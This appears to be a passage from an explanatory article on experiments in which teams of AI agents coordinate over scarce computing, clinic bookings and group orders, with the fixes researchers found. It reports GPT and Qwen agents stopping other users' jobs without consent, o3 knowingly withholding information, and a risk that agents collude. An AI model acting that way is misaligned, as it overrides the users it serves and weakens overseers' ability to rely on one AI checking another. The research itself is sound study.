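The computing budget was too small to run everyone's jobs, so the agents had to decide which jobs to drop. Teams that could not talk achieved 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Even when agents could talk, the share that ever acted fell as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Larger teams also lost value by spending the budget on jobs that never finished.

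GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because someone had to cut jobs and the agents rarely agreed on which.

A team can achieve a lower total than a single agent without a coordination failure in the sense used here, because a single agent can raise the total by dropping one researcher's jobs, and that researcher might have preferred the team's result. But when a team achieves 2% of the possible value, there is almost certainly some other plan that every user would have preferred.

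The clinic showed how little a model's performance alone can reveal about its performance in a team. It was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment and rebooking that person. Each patient had a separate agent. In half the scenarios, the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, with these results:

| Model | One agent (%) | Team (%) | Team's result as a share of one agent's |
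|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6 | 56.9 | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76.3 | 67.9 | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2 | 44.9 | 64% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 75% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest alone, but its score fell the most when it worked in a team. Its team scored 92.8% when each patient gave all the facts in one call, so its main difficulty was combining scattered facts. Opus 5 had a different problem. When facts were scattered, its teams failed to get some patients an appointment in time, even though for 80% of those patients at least one agent had every fact about the urgency by the end. Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

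### Fixes that worked

Paliskara and colleagues recovered much of the loss, but the remedy depended on the setting. In the clinic, they told agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, higher than the single agents had scored without these instructions.

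For the computing budget, adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not. For the software release, teams with a leader reached 97% of the best possible value when they knew the order of priority and which change to drop. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the leader once they knew the order.

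Having a leader made almost no difference to the group orders, where the problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it had seen the message before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without it.

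These fixes support Anthropic's view that models often have the ability to coordinate but don't use it unprompted. They also show that separate agents can do at least as well as a single agent. But in each case, the researchers had to identify the problem and had the authority to change the rules. When agents from different companies interact, nobody may have that authority.

Better coordination also can't make up for what agents don't know about the people they serve. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in books, then sent an agent to trade a book for them. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about what their owners liked. When Anthropic reran the market, the choice of model affected the agents' bargaining results more than their instructions did. In the clinic, by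 contrast, a few instructions raised the performance of Sonnet 5 teams well above that of ordinary Opus 5 teams.

### From experiments to future systems

Several trends suggest that more capable models will coordinate better. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 pooled facts far better than the other models, and nearly all of its conflicts ended in a truce. Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lose less when they split a task, and that simple instructions recover part of the remaining loss. Large groups of agents also already do valuable work together. Paliskara and colleagues mention OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many agents produced together. If progress continues at this rate, many of the failures that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026 may soon disappear.

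Those failures come mostly from poor skill, however. Greater skill would not by itself remove any reason an agent has to defect, flood a queue or hide information. In the study of withheld help, OpenAI's o3 understood the task and still kept information back. Agents that get better at coordinating may also get better at colluding.

Researchers invented the users and made resources scarce in these experiments, so the results don't show how often agents will fail in ordinary use. They are better evidence of why agents fail. For example, when orders that had failed succeed after researchers add a rule about reading messages, unread messages were probably part of the problem.

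Most teams also consisted of copies of one model, which could make the results look too good or too bad. Copies tend to choose the same task or flood the same queue, but they share conventions that agents from different developers lack, as Hayler and colleagues showed with paired programs. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about systems from rival companies, which are central to the question of whether one AI system could keep another in check.

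Runs of a few hours also give agents little time to build a reputation or settle on rules. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a longer project, the AI Village. For more than a year, different AI agents with memory files have worked towards shared goals and talked by email and group chat. This is closer to how an organisation works, but without a comparison group it is harder to tell why the agents succeed or fail.

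None of these studies tested agents that could prove what they would do, bind themselves irrevocably or merge, and Yudkowsky's claim relies on such abilities. Neither the failures of today's models nor a truce between three copies of Mythos 5 therefore settles his claim about superintelligences. The studies are better evidence about the systems that will come before superintelligence. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, which other researchers could use to track progress. If teams of later models matched a single agent without a leader or special instructions, Anthropic's conclusion would look weaker, especially if nobody had trained those models to coordinate.
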